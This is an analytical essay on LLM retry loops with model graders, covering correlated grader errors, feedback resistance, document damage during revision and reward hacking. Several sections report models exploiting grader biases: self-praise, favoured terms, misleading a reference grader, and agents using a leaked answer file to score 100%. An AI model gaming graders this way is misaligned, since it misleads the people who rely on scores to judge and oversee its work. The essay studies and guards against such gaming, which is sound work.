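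These experiments mostly have the grader choose between two answers, while the grader in a retry loop is usually given only one. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to a loop because its graders score answers against a rubric. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, one small Gemma model overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference for theirs. The bias was relatively small for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

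### When different models make the same mistakes

If a grader fails mostly because it can't answer the question, replacing it with another model that can't answer it won't help, and neither will adding one as a second grader.

Suppose a grader has 60% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, as in the earlier example, and a developer adds a second grader with the same rates. The loop now rejects an output if either grader flags it. The first grader misses 40 of every 100 wrong outputs. If the second grader's mistakes are independent of the first's, it catches 24 of those 40, which raises combined recall to 84%. If it tends to miss the same errors, it may catch only 4 of the 40.

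The table shows accuracy after one round, starting from 60%. As before, the generator fixes half of the wrong outputs sent back to it and breaks 40% of the right ones.

| Graders | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 60% | 10% | 69.6% |
| Two with independent mistakes | 84% | 19% | 72.2% |
| Two that miss mostly the same errors but raise independent false alarms | 64% | 19% | 68.2% |
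| Two that always agree | 60% | 10% | 69.6% |

In the third row, the second grader makes the loop worse because it adds many false alarms and catches hardly any additional errors. Majority voting also helps less when graders make the same mistakes. Three independent graders with these rates would have a combined recall of 64.8% and a false-alarm rate of 2.8%. Three graders that always agree would do no better than one.

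Real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when their companies and architectures differed.

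*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trend. It also reports that model graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, so a grader can favour a similar model as well as itself. GitHub's reasoning for pairing Claude and GPT models is that a different model is less likely to have the same blind spots. That is sensible, but these results suggest the benefit may shrink as models improve.

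The results from the panels described earlier are consistent with this. Majority voting helped little in *Beyond Consensus*, where most graders missed the same kinds of errors. Varying the prompts helped Naik and colleagues' proof-checking panel much more, even though every member was the same small model.

Letting copies of a model discuss their answers seems to be less useful than taking a majority vote over separate answers. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 answer maths problems and then revise their answers after reading each other's. Accuracy after two rounds was 83.0%, using nine responses per problem. A majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%. Voting works better when mistakes are independent, and discussion can spread one copy's mistake to the others.

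Before adding a second grader, a developer can test it on outputs the first grader passed, some wrong and some right. Unlike the second grader's overall accuracy, the share it flags in each group shows how many more errors it would catch and how many false alarms it would add.

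## Do models act well on correct feedback?

A generator can fail to fix an output even when the feedback is correct. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, a perfect list of defects raised the share of constraints met only from 84% to 90%. To measure the generator's failures, researchers have to remove the grader's errors, most cleanly by using tasks that a program can check.

### Exact reports on checkable rules

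In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models three kinds of writing task. A length task sets an exact word count, from 10 to 500 words, and requires a few specific words or phrases. A word-placement task requires certain words, often at a given position or at the end of a given sentence. A sentence task sets the number of sentences and either forbids certain words or limits the length of each sentence.

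After each failed draft, a program reported every remaining violation. On a length task, for example, the report gave the current and target word counts, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing phrases. The model could revise up to eight times, and the same program decided whether a draft passed. The table shows the share of tasks that each model passed with its first draft and after revision:

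| Model | Length: first draft | Length: revised | Word placement: first draft | Word placement: revised | Sentences: first draft | Sentences: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.8% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 52.9% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 96.2% | 51.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 33.3% | 50.8% | 71.3% | 97.3% |
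| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 43.0% | 47.3% | 65.4% | 91.9% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 30.0% | 24.6% | 40.2% | 75.0% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.5% | 22.7% | 24.2% | 26.0% | 26.5% |

Average final success across the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The loop greatly helped GPT-5.6 Sol on length tasks, which it would otherwise have failed about 95% of the time, but barely helped Qwen3 1.7B.

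Even GPT-5.6 Sol needed several rounds to hit an exact word count. Its first revision fixed 29% of the failed drafts, its second fixed 45% of those that remained, its third 58% and its fourth 75%. The correction rate rose with each round, probably because each revision brought the text closer to the target, and a draft that is 2 words too long is easier to fix than one that is 20 words too long.

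A model's size doesn't reliably predict how well it revises. Llama 3.1 8B did much better on length tasks than Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many parameters. Better first drafts don't explain its success, because when Llama and three other small open-weight models revised the same drafts, Llama's success rate was 42 to 77 percentage points higher than the others'. Llama also did better with the other models' drafts (81% to 85%) than with its own (76%).

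### How revisions miss the target

The researchers tested how models respond to a correction by keeping the drafts fixed and changing only the target word count. They compared the number of words each model was told to add or delete with the number it actually did.

Some models under-correct. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when told to do anything from deleting 10 words to adding 20. Qwen3 32B could delete too many words when told to cut and add too few when told to expand. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions had mixed effects. It largely stopped Llama 3.1 8B from ignoring requests to delete words. After fine-tuning, Qwen3 8B made fewer edits that increased the error, but it more often left the word count unchanged.

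A model whose typical edit is about the right size can still fail most tasks. Gemma 2 9B's median edit was close to the requested change, both when lengthening and when shortening text, but the model passed only 29.6% of length tasks. The median doesn't show how much individual edits varied, and an edit that misses by one word still fails. The revised text must also keep all the required phrases.

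On length tasks, 85% of failed runs repeated an earlier draft exactly, and 55% ended with the same draft three times in a row. Others alternated between a few drafts. Runs with more repetition in the first four revisions were much less likely to succeed later, even after the researchers allowed for how far the draft was from the target. Developers can easily check for repetition as a warning sign, though this doesn't prove that it causes failure.

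Allowing these runs more revisions helped little. Of 144 failed runs continued for up to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, 10 of them from Llama 3.1 8B. Nineteen runs ran out of room in the model's context window.

Self-Refine keeps the full history to prevent repeated mistakes, but in some models the history may make them more likely. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that six small models became more likely to repeat a failed tool call once the call and its error message were in the transcript. In 19% of cases, the model's most likely output was an exact copy of the failed call, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the transcript, whatever the error message said.

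*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* tested this explanation by removing the history from runs that had started to repeat, leaving only the task, the current draft and its report. On length tasks, this raised the share of runs whose next draft was new by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B, but it raised final success by only 11 and 5 points, to 22% and 8%. On the other tasks, it sometimes made repetition more common and seldom changed final success much. A developer can try clearing the history when a loop gets stuck, but the new draft often has new faults.

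### Wrong answers that survive a correct critique

Feedback on word count specifies exactly what to change, but feedback on a reasoning problem leaves the generator to work out what follows from the criticism. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this using critiques from GPT-4.1 mini, which saw the right answer, and a worked solution where one existed, before writing each critique. A filter removed the final answer from the critique. Five models, including Claude 3.7 with extended reasoning, had up to ten attempts at each problem.

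Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below what a model would reach if it used all the feedback. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below that level. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they ended 3 to 8 points below.

OpenAI's o4-mini sorted the two Claude versions' remaining errors by cause. It attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the model and dataset, to the solver failing to use clear and accurate feedback. Most of the rest came from faulty critiques. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini on 96% of a sample.

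Jiang and colleagues call this failure "feedback resistance", but the label covers both being unable to do a task and repeating rejected answers. In one synthetic task, models had to multiply numbers by the rules of base 16, and none exceeded 20% accuracy after ten attempts, possibly because they could not do the calculation even after a good explanation. Multiple-choice questions give clearer evidence that models repeat rejected answers. On GPQA, which has four options per question, a program that never repeated a rejected option would reach 100% by its fourth attempt. Llama 4 Maverick, told only that its answer was wrong, reached about 86% after ten.

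The researchers could not explain why the models kept giving wrong answers after correct feedback. The problem did not depend on the model's confidence, how familiar the subject was, or the number of reasoning steps. Generating 25 answers at a time and discarding those that had already failed helped somewhat, but accuracy still fell short of the target. Different models repeatedly failed on different questions, so passing a question to another model may work better than sending the first model another critique.

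Requiring a model to acknowledge a critique may not help. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), a study of multi-agent mathematics, found that when the solver had to acknowledge the reviewer's advice, the final pass rate fell from 85.2% to 82.5% and the measured rate of neglected advice rose from 49% to 79%. A solver can write that it accepts a point without changing its solution. Results improved when the reviewer's comments went directly into the solver's working context.

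### Telling the model what it missed

Models do much better when the feedback states which requirements are unmet. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 marks every item as met. The models revised their answers both with and without a list of the items that GPT-4.1 had marked as unmet.

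| Model | First answer | Fifth answer, no feedback | Fifth answer, told the unmet items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.5% | 18.7% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

These results look far better than those in *Feedback Friction*, but the feedback is also more informative. Most of the checklists were written from reference answers, so an unmet item may reveal part of the answer, while *Feedback Friction* masked the final answer.

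In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the whole checklist while revising but was not told which items it had failed, and it reached 75.8%. It had not seen the checklist before its first answer, so much of this gain may come from the extra information rather than from revision, as in Huang and colleagues' rerun of Self-Refine.

When Lee and colleagues showed models only half of the checklist, the models fixed those items but still struggled with the others. So if a grader finds only 60% of the defects, the generator can't be relied on to find the rest.

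Some of those improvements would happen without any feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model revised responses that had drawn complaints from real users. It resolved 70% of the complaints without seeing them and 89% when it saw them. A small model resolved 26% and 53%, respectively.

### Does the content of a critique matter?

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether adding an explanation to a correct verdict helps. GPT-4 had up to 15 attempts at each of 100 problems per task, and an error-free checker decided when to stop. Depending on the condition, the feedback included only the verdict, the verdict and the first error, or the verdict and every error. In another condition, GPT-4 received no feedback and sampled a new answer each time.

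| Task | Single attempt | "Wrong" only | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% |

On graph colouring and disguised Blocksworld, resampling did about as well as detailed feedback. On the Game of 24, resampling did somewhat worse than feedback after 15 attempts, but reached 42% after 25. Fresh attempts also use fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with every failure. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from enough guesses and a reliable checker.

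Blocksworld, which involves planning how to stack blocks, is an exception. Feedback that named the first error raised GPT-4's accuracy from 60% to 87%, compared with 72% from 25 fresh attempts. The same kind of feedback didn't help in a disguised version of the task, which replaces the familiar words with unrelated ones. Perhaps GPT-4 could use such feedback only when it understood the actions involved.

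*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning and the 29% of training questions that it got wrong in all four attempts. The model corrected its answers to 7% of these questions when told only that its solution was incorrect, and to 55% when given a step-by-step critique written by a model. Only about 60% of those critiques counted as valid.

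The model still repaired only 7% when the correct final answer was added to the bare verdict, which is odd because it could have copied the answer. It may have been bad at using short feedback of any kind, which would exaggerate the advantage of a long critique. A step-by-step critique can also contain corrected working, so the critic may have solved part of the problem.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they used different problems. Stechly and colleagues included problems that GPT-4 solved occasionally, and more guesses are enough to solve those. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions on which four guesses had already failed, so more guesses were unlikely to help. The feedback also differed, since Zhang's critiques covered the model's reasoning, while Stechly's checker identified a broken rule.

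*Feedback Friction* also gives evidence that detailed critiques help on hard problems. On AIME 2024, Llama 4 Maverick solved 22 of 30 problems when given GPT-4.1 mini's critiques, and 14 when told only that its answers were wrong. However, GPT-4.1 mini had seen the solutions, which graders normally don't see.

More recent results favour feedback when the first prompt omits some of what the answer needs. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five independent attempts with five successive attempts with feedback between them. On one set of 28 specialist reasoning tasks, independent attempts solved at most about 14%, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% with feedback. Critiques tended to fix far more failures when the critic could see the grading rubric. Part of the advantage of feedback comes from new information, because independent attempts can't reveal a requirement missing from the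 prompt.

A model's ability to use feedback also differs from its ability to succeed by trying repeatedly without it. On 40 programming tasks, four models' success rates were within 11 points of each other after five independent attempts, but 52 points apart when the models saw details of the failed tests. Yen and colleagues simulated a developer who uses ten of these tasks to choose a model, then runs it in a feedback loop on new tasks. Choosing by independent attempts led to 70.8% success on the new tasks, while choosing by three attempts with feedback led to 96.8% and cost less.

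### What happens to the rest of a long report?

A model can make every change the user asked for and still make the output worse. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well five research agents revise their reports. One model graded each report against a rubric for the question, then another turned one unmet criterion into a naturally worded request for more content. The agents also received separate formatting requests, which should not change the content.

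| Agent | Requested content added | Covered criteria that got worse | Formatting request met | Covered criteria that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | 98.5% | 14.8% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | 85.5% | 27.8% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | 91.1% | 23.9% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% | 94.3% | 23.2% |
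| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 94.9% | 14.0% |

(The paper's headline range of 16–28% matches each agent's average over these two kinds of request and a third, which only told the agent to reflect and revise.)

Suppose a report covers 12 of 20 criteria and the user asks the agent to add one more. If the agent adds it 90% of the time and damages 30% of the covered criteria, the report gains 0.9 criteria on average, but 3.6 others get worse. Some of those only drop from full to partial coverage. Even so, four of the five agents covered less of the rubric overall after adding the requested content, on all three sets of questions.

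The grader's inconsistency may explain some of the damage, but not most of it, at least for LangChain's agent. Only 8.5% of that agent's covered criteria got worse after the request to reflect and revise, compared with 38.6% after the request for content.

On one question set, a formatting request also reduced the share of cited claims that their sources supported, from 63.6% to 43.7% for OpenAI's agent and from 71.7% to 36.1% for Perplexity's. Someone who asked for bullet points could see that they had been added and not notice that the citations had become less reliable.

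Over several rounds, agents also lost edits they had made earlier. Chen and colleagues tried more careful prompts and a separate agent for revisions, but neither solved the problem. A loop that checks only the latest complaint would miss these losses, so the grader has to recheck the earlier requirements each round.

These agents use fairly old models, but newer ones also damage documents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested models on editing tasks from 52 professional fields. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 made few but severe errors, corrupting an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 editing interactions.

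Two even newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, passed at least 98.8% of each kind of checkable task when given exact reports and up to eight revisions. But a length task requires the text to keep only about four listed words or phrases, most of them single words, so a revision could delete the best argument and still pass. Nobody can list in advance everything a revision of a research report should preserve, and neither study of long documents tested these two models.

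## What happens when outputs are optimised against the grader?

A loop can also go wrong by optimising for the grader's score instead of for quality. Picking the highest-scoring draft favours good drafts, but also drafts that the grader overrates. Revision can have the same effect, because each round keeps what the grader rated well and changes what it criticised. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task better. This can happen even when the system has no information about the flaws.

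### A grader that is right 98% of the time

Suppose that a grader scores drafts out of 10, and

```
score = quality + grader error
```

Suppose 80% of a generator's drafts have a quality of 6 and 18% have a quality of 8, and the grader scores all of these correctly. The other 2% contain invented facts and have a quality of 3, but they read so well that the grader gives them 9. A developer who tests this grader on ordinary drafts will find that it is right 98% of the time and that its average score is only 0.12 too high.

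Now suppose the generator writes n drafts and the loop keeps the one with the highest score. If any draft is overrated, the loop will choose it. The chance of this is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Drafts per task | Average score of the chosen draft | Average quality of the chosen draft | Chance that the chosen draft is overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 2% |
| 4 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 8% |
| 8 | 7.8 | 6.9 | 15% |
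| 16 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 28% |
| 64 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 73% |

Quality rises at first because a larger pool of drafts is more likely to contain a good one. It peaks at seven drafts and then falls, while the grader's score keeps rising. With 64 drafts, the chosen draft is on average much worse than a single draft taken without any selection.

Quality falls here because the grader consistently overrates one kind of bad draft. Random errors are less harmful. If quality and error varied independently, in bell curves of equal width, half of every gain in score would be a real gain in quality. An error that adds the same amount to every score doesn't affect the choice at all, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, because the ranking stays the same. (It would matter in a loop with a fixed pass mark, where a generous grader passes more bad drafts.)

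The resampling loop described earlier is safer in this respect. It accepts the first draft that passes instead of searching for the highest score.

### Essays that impressed only their grader

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found this problem in a revision loop. GPT-3.5 served as both author and grader, and revised 23 human-written personal essays for college applications five times each, using a rubric that covered grammar, depth, detail and style. Three human annotators rated each version on the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay.

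The grader and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. As the essays were revised, the grader's scores rose well above the annotators' scores, which fell in the last round. The two sets of scores agreed only on grammar and punctuation, where both kept rising. On the other criteria, the annotators' scores either levelled off after one revision or fell.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each essay separately, without access to the conversation or any influence on the revisions. These scores stayed close to the human ones. Since the same model graded in both settings, how GPT-3.5 generally scores essays can't explain the gap, so the cause must involve the loop.

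Shared context seems to have contributed. The author and the grader each saw one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the grader's scores diverged from the human ones, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though with only 23 essays, a smaller gap could easily go undetected. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of a model reading the same conversation start to misread the rubric in the same way.

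GPT-4 was less affected. Its scores were also too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds. The problem may therefore shrink as models improve, and these models are now very old.

### A more encouraging result with research papers

*AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer loop on 30 machine-learning papers, 25 of which a major conference had rejected. An agent revised each paper five times. It could change the code and run new experiments as well as edit the text. A model reviewer then assessed the new version without seeing earlier drafts, reviews or scores.

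The reviewer's scores rose from round to round, and so did those from Stanford Reviewer, a separate system whose reviews the agent never saw. This is the opposite of the usual pattern in reward hacking. This loop might do better than the essay loop because the reviewer had no shared history with the agent, and because a new experiment adds evidence, which rewording can't do.

The independent check, Stanford Reviewer, is also a model, though, and could be overrating the same things as the loop's own reviewer. Both agree only partly with human reviewers. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking as humans, Stanford Reviewer scores 0.51 and the loop's reviewer 0.57. Vats and colleagues also report that papers improved more when the agent revised with reviews than with a fixed prompt, but only the loop's own reviewer scored that comparison, and it had also supplied the reviews.

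The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing experiments, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the underlying idea, partly because it was told to keep the paper's central contribution fixed.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) found a similar rise in scores when model reviewers reassessed papers they had rejected. After one revision, the average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for papers written by models and from 5.66 to 6.02 for papers written by people. This rise is much weaker evidence that the papers improved, because an inconsistent reviewer will tend to give papers it rejected a higher score on a second reading even if nobody has changed them.

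### Training against a grader

Using a grader's scores to train a model puts much more pressure on the grader. In rubric-based training, a grader marks each answer against a rubric, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model this way on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the answers but had no influence on the training.

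At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as met and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak grader made about seven times as many. Both gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required point, or was on roughly the right topic.

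A better grader did not make up for gaps in the rubric. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred those from the model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

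The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while only about 9% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. A model can meet criteria for inclusion by writing more, and the answers did become longer, with more false claims. A retry loop with a rubric full of "mentions X" criteria could push a generator the same way.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a held-out grader can also fail. They trained small graders to imitate a reference grader, gpt-oss-120b, and then used the small graders to train other models. Some of the small graders reasoned before scoring and others did not, but on ordinary outputs the two kinds differed fairly little in how well they agreed with the reference.

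In training, however, graders that didn't reason gave rising scores while the reference grader's scores began to fall. With graders that did reason, both scores rose, but the reference grader's rose largely because the trained models had learned to mislead it. One of these models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark by misleading the benchmark's grader, GPT-4.1.

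High accuracy on a test set does little to prevent a grader from failing when outputs are optimised against it. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained a grader to recognise humanlike replies, and it was right 90.8% of the time on the paper's test set. A chat model trained with this grader gave replies that sounded natural but ignored logical consistency.

Still, a grader's bias doesn't always lead to reward hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases by adding a bonus whenever an answer contained a certain feature, such as favoured words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 training steps. It tended to learn this sooner when the feature often appeared in good answers anyway. In the other two settings, the model never exploited the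 bias, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

Where exploitation did appear, it could undo the benefit of training. The model's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training with no planted bias, but fell from 42.8 to 36.1 when the grader instead rewarded self-praise.

These experiments involve hundreds of rounds of training, so their effect sizes don't apply to a loop with three retries. Such a loop is closer to the four-draft row in the numerical example, where selection still improves quality.

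### Self-improving agents

A self-improving agent falls between the two cases. Its model stays the same, but another model repeatedly rewrites its instructions and keeps the versions that score best. Any flaw introduced into the instructions then affects every later output.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. The paper reports eleven kinds of failure but lists twelve. In the clearest case of reward hacking, the optimiser detected that the grader favoured certain terms and instructed the agent to use them in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

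Several other failures were not the grader's fault:

- In one test, agents found a file with the expected answers and scored 100%. Without access to the file, the same agent scored 68.1%.
- A data error labelled a contract with missing tax clauses as compliant. The agent had correctly flagged it, so the optimiser deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's instructions.
- An optimiser that was supposed to improve a code grader replaced its whole rubric with a placeholder. The grader's replies became unreadable, the software recorded a default score of 3 each time, and this happened to be closer to the reference scores than the original grader had been. The loop chose the empty rubric as the winner.

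Wahi also tried to make the code grader less lenient by changing its instructions. The table shows how often its scores exactly matched the reference scores for 54 code directories, and its average error on a five-point scale.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original instructions | 25 of 54 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 of 54 | 0.69 |
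| 3 | Limits on scores for code with memory leaks | 25 of 54 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 of 54 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on scores for a second kind of leak | 23 of 54 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 28 of 54 | 0.57 |

According to Wahi, the grader had often noticed the problem but misjudged it. For example, it gave 4 out of 5 to code that silently discarded every error, and praised this as "defensive". Telling such a grader to look more carefully won't help, because it has already noticed the problem. Wahi concludes that requiring the reply to follow a set order works better than giving advice about what to value.

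The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The last round matched only three more directories than the first, each figure comes from a single run, and a model supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores. Instructions can also work when they target a specific trick. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a model in training began adding claims like "all instructions are followed" to its answers. The researchers gave the grader two more criteria for spotting such claims, and report that these solved the problem in their experiments. It's probably easier to warn a grader about one known trick than to make it less lenient in general.

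Wahi proposes using the grader as an adviser and leaving the decisions to fixed checks. Ordinary software first checks each proposed change to the instructions, for example that it doesn't alter the output format. A model grader then reviews the change, but it can't approve anything the software has rejected. Finally, the system runs the tests again and reverses the change if the pass rate has fallen.

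In about 50 rounds of optimisation, these safeguards activated 13 times. In six of those cases, the model grader had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence that a grader can't predict how a change to the instructions will work just by reading it.

But in many of the tests a language model decides whether an answer passes, so the final check is less fixed than it sounds. The change that taught the agent to use terms the grader scored highly raised the pass rate, so this rule would have kept it. Testing on held-out cases would probably not have caught it either if the same grader had scored them.

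The paper is a field report, not a controlled comparison, and Wahi built and ran the system it recommends. The software is internal, most of the test sets have fewer than 20 cases, and all the models come from one family. Wahi acknowledges that the system could repeat the original problem, because the optimiser gets up to three attempts to satisfy the model grader and remembers its earlier objections.

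### Longer, blander and finally fixed

Writing quality is especially hard to protect, because no fixed check can identify good prose. Two common kinds of drift are greater length, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, and blandness. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers at a conference on human-computer interaction, summarises earlier experiments on writing with models. In one, essays by different people became more alike when a model helped to write them. In another, ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to each other. A grader that sees one text at a time can't detect this similarity.

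Repeated polishing soon stops changing a text. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, asked GPT-5.5 to improve 50 machine-learning abstracts ten times in a row without a grader. With random sampling turned off, the first round changed about 6% of the text on average and the last changed 0.03%. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after an average of 2.6 rounds.

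Wu and colleagues argue that the abstracts improved, since Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the final version in all ten cases it judged. It gave the final versions a perfect 5 for clarity, conciseness and scientific style, compared with 3.5 to 4.0 for the originals. But no people rated them, and a model may simply give higher scores to the kind of text that another model's revisions converge on. A developer can still stop polishing after two or three rounds, since later rounds change almost nothing.

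A text that stops changing isn't necessarily correct. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) found that repeated bug-fixing also ends in a fixed version or a cycle of versions. Sometimes the code stopped changing only because the model tried to replace a passage that wasn't in the file. The researchers suggest that a model has often learned just one correct way to write a piece of code, and handles code that is correct but different poorly. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) cites findings that when models repeatedly rewrite a text, its positivity and difficulty drift towards stable values. Repeated rewriting would probably remove some of a writer's unusual style.

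### How can a developer tell?

The best warning sign is a widening gap between the scores from the loop's grader and those from a held-out judge, which has no influence on the loop. In the numerical example, the gap between score and quality grows from 0.1 points with one draft to 4.3 points with 64 drafts. A constant gap matters less, since the held-out judge may be stricter. Wahi therefore suggests subtracting the gap that existed before optimisation.

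The loop's own score can't show when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak grader, the training score ended at or near its highest, long after the panel's score had peaked. A held-out grader works better, and in Pan and colleagues' experiment even the same model was good enough once it judged each essay separately. Having a grader also judge outputs without the rubric can reveal what the rubric leaves out. But Liu and colleagues' models misled their reference grader too, so people should also read some of the outputs.

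Some signs of reward hacking are visible in the outputs. Wang, Hao and colleagues dated its start by combining the widening gap with a second measure, the share of high-scoring answers that contained the rewarded feature. In practice, developers don't know the feature in advance, but they can look for phrases that become common in high-scoring answers, answers that keep getting longer, or answers that include praise of themselves. A sudden jump in one score while related measures stay flat is also suspicious, as with the agent that learned which terms the grader rewarded.

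A perfect score can also be a warning sign. Wahi discovered the leaked answers because the agents passed a faulty test case that expected them to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest analysis would have produced that answer. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases.

Human reviewers should read the outputs the loop selected, not a sample of ordinary drafts. In the numerical example, ten ordinary drafts have an 18% chance of including an overrated one. If the loop picks each output from 16 drafts, ten selected outputs have a 96% chance of including one.

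## Which loop designs improve results?

The loops with the best results mostly get their feedback from a search engine, a test suite, a critic trained for the task, or many separate checks of the same output, rather than relying on a model's opinion of its own answer. Only some studies have compared such loops with fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute.

### Search and code execution

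In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) let a model check its answers with outside tools. For factual questions, ChatGPT wrote an answer, searched Google for evidence, criticised the answer using the results and corrected it. For maths problems, it wrote short programs, and a Python interpreter returned the result or an error message. The table compares ChatGPT's first answers with its answers after the same loop, with and without the tool. Scores for factual questions measure word overlap with the reference answer, and scores for maths are the percentage of problems solved.

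| Task | First answer | Loop without the tool | Loop with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigNQ) | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| Questions needing several facts (HotpotQA) | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8k) | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| Short word problems (SVAMP) | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| Problems about tables (TabMWP) | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |

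On the questions, search accounted for most of the average gain, which was 7.7 points with it and 2.3 without it. The interpreter mattered much less in maths, where the loop gained 7.0 points with it and 5.5 without it, so most of that gain came from a second look at the program.

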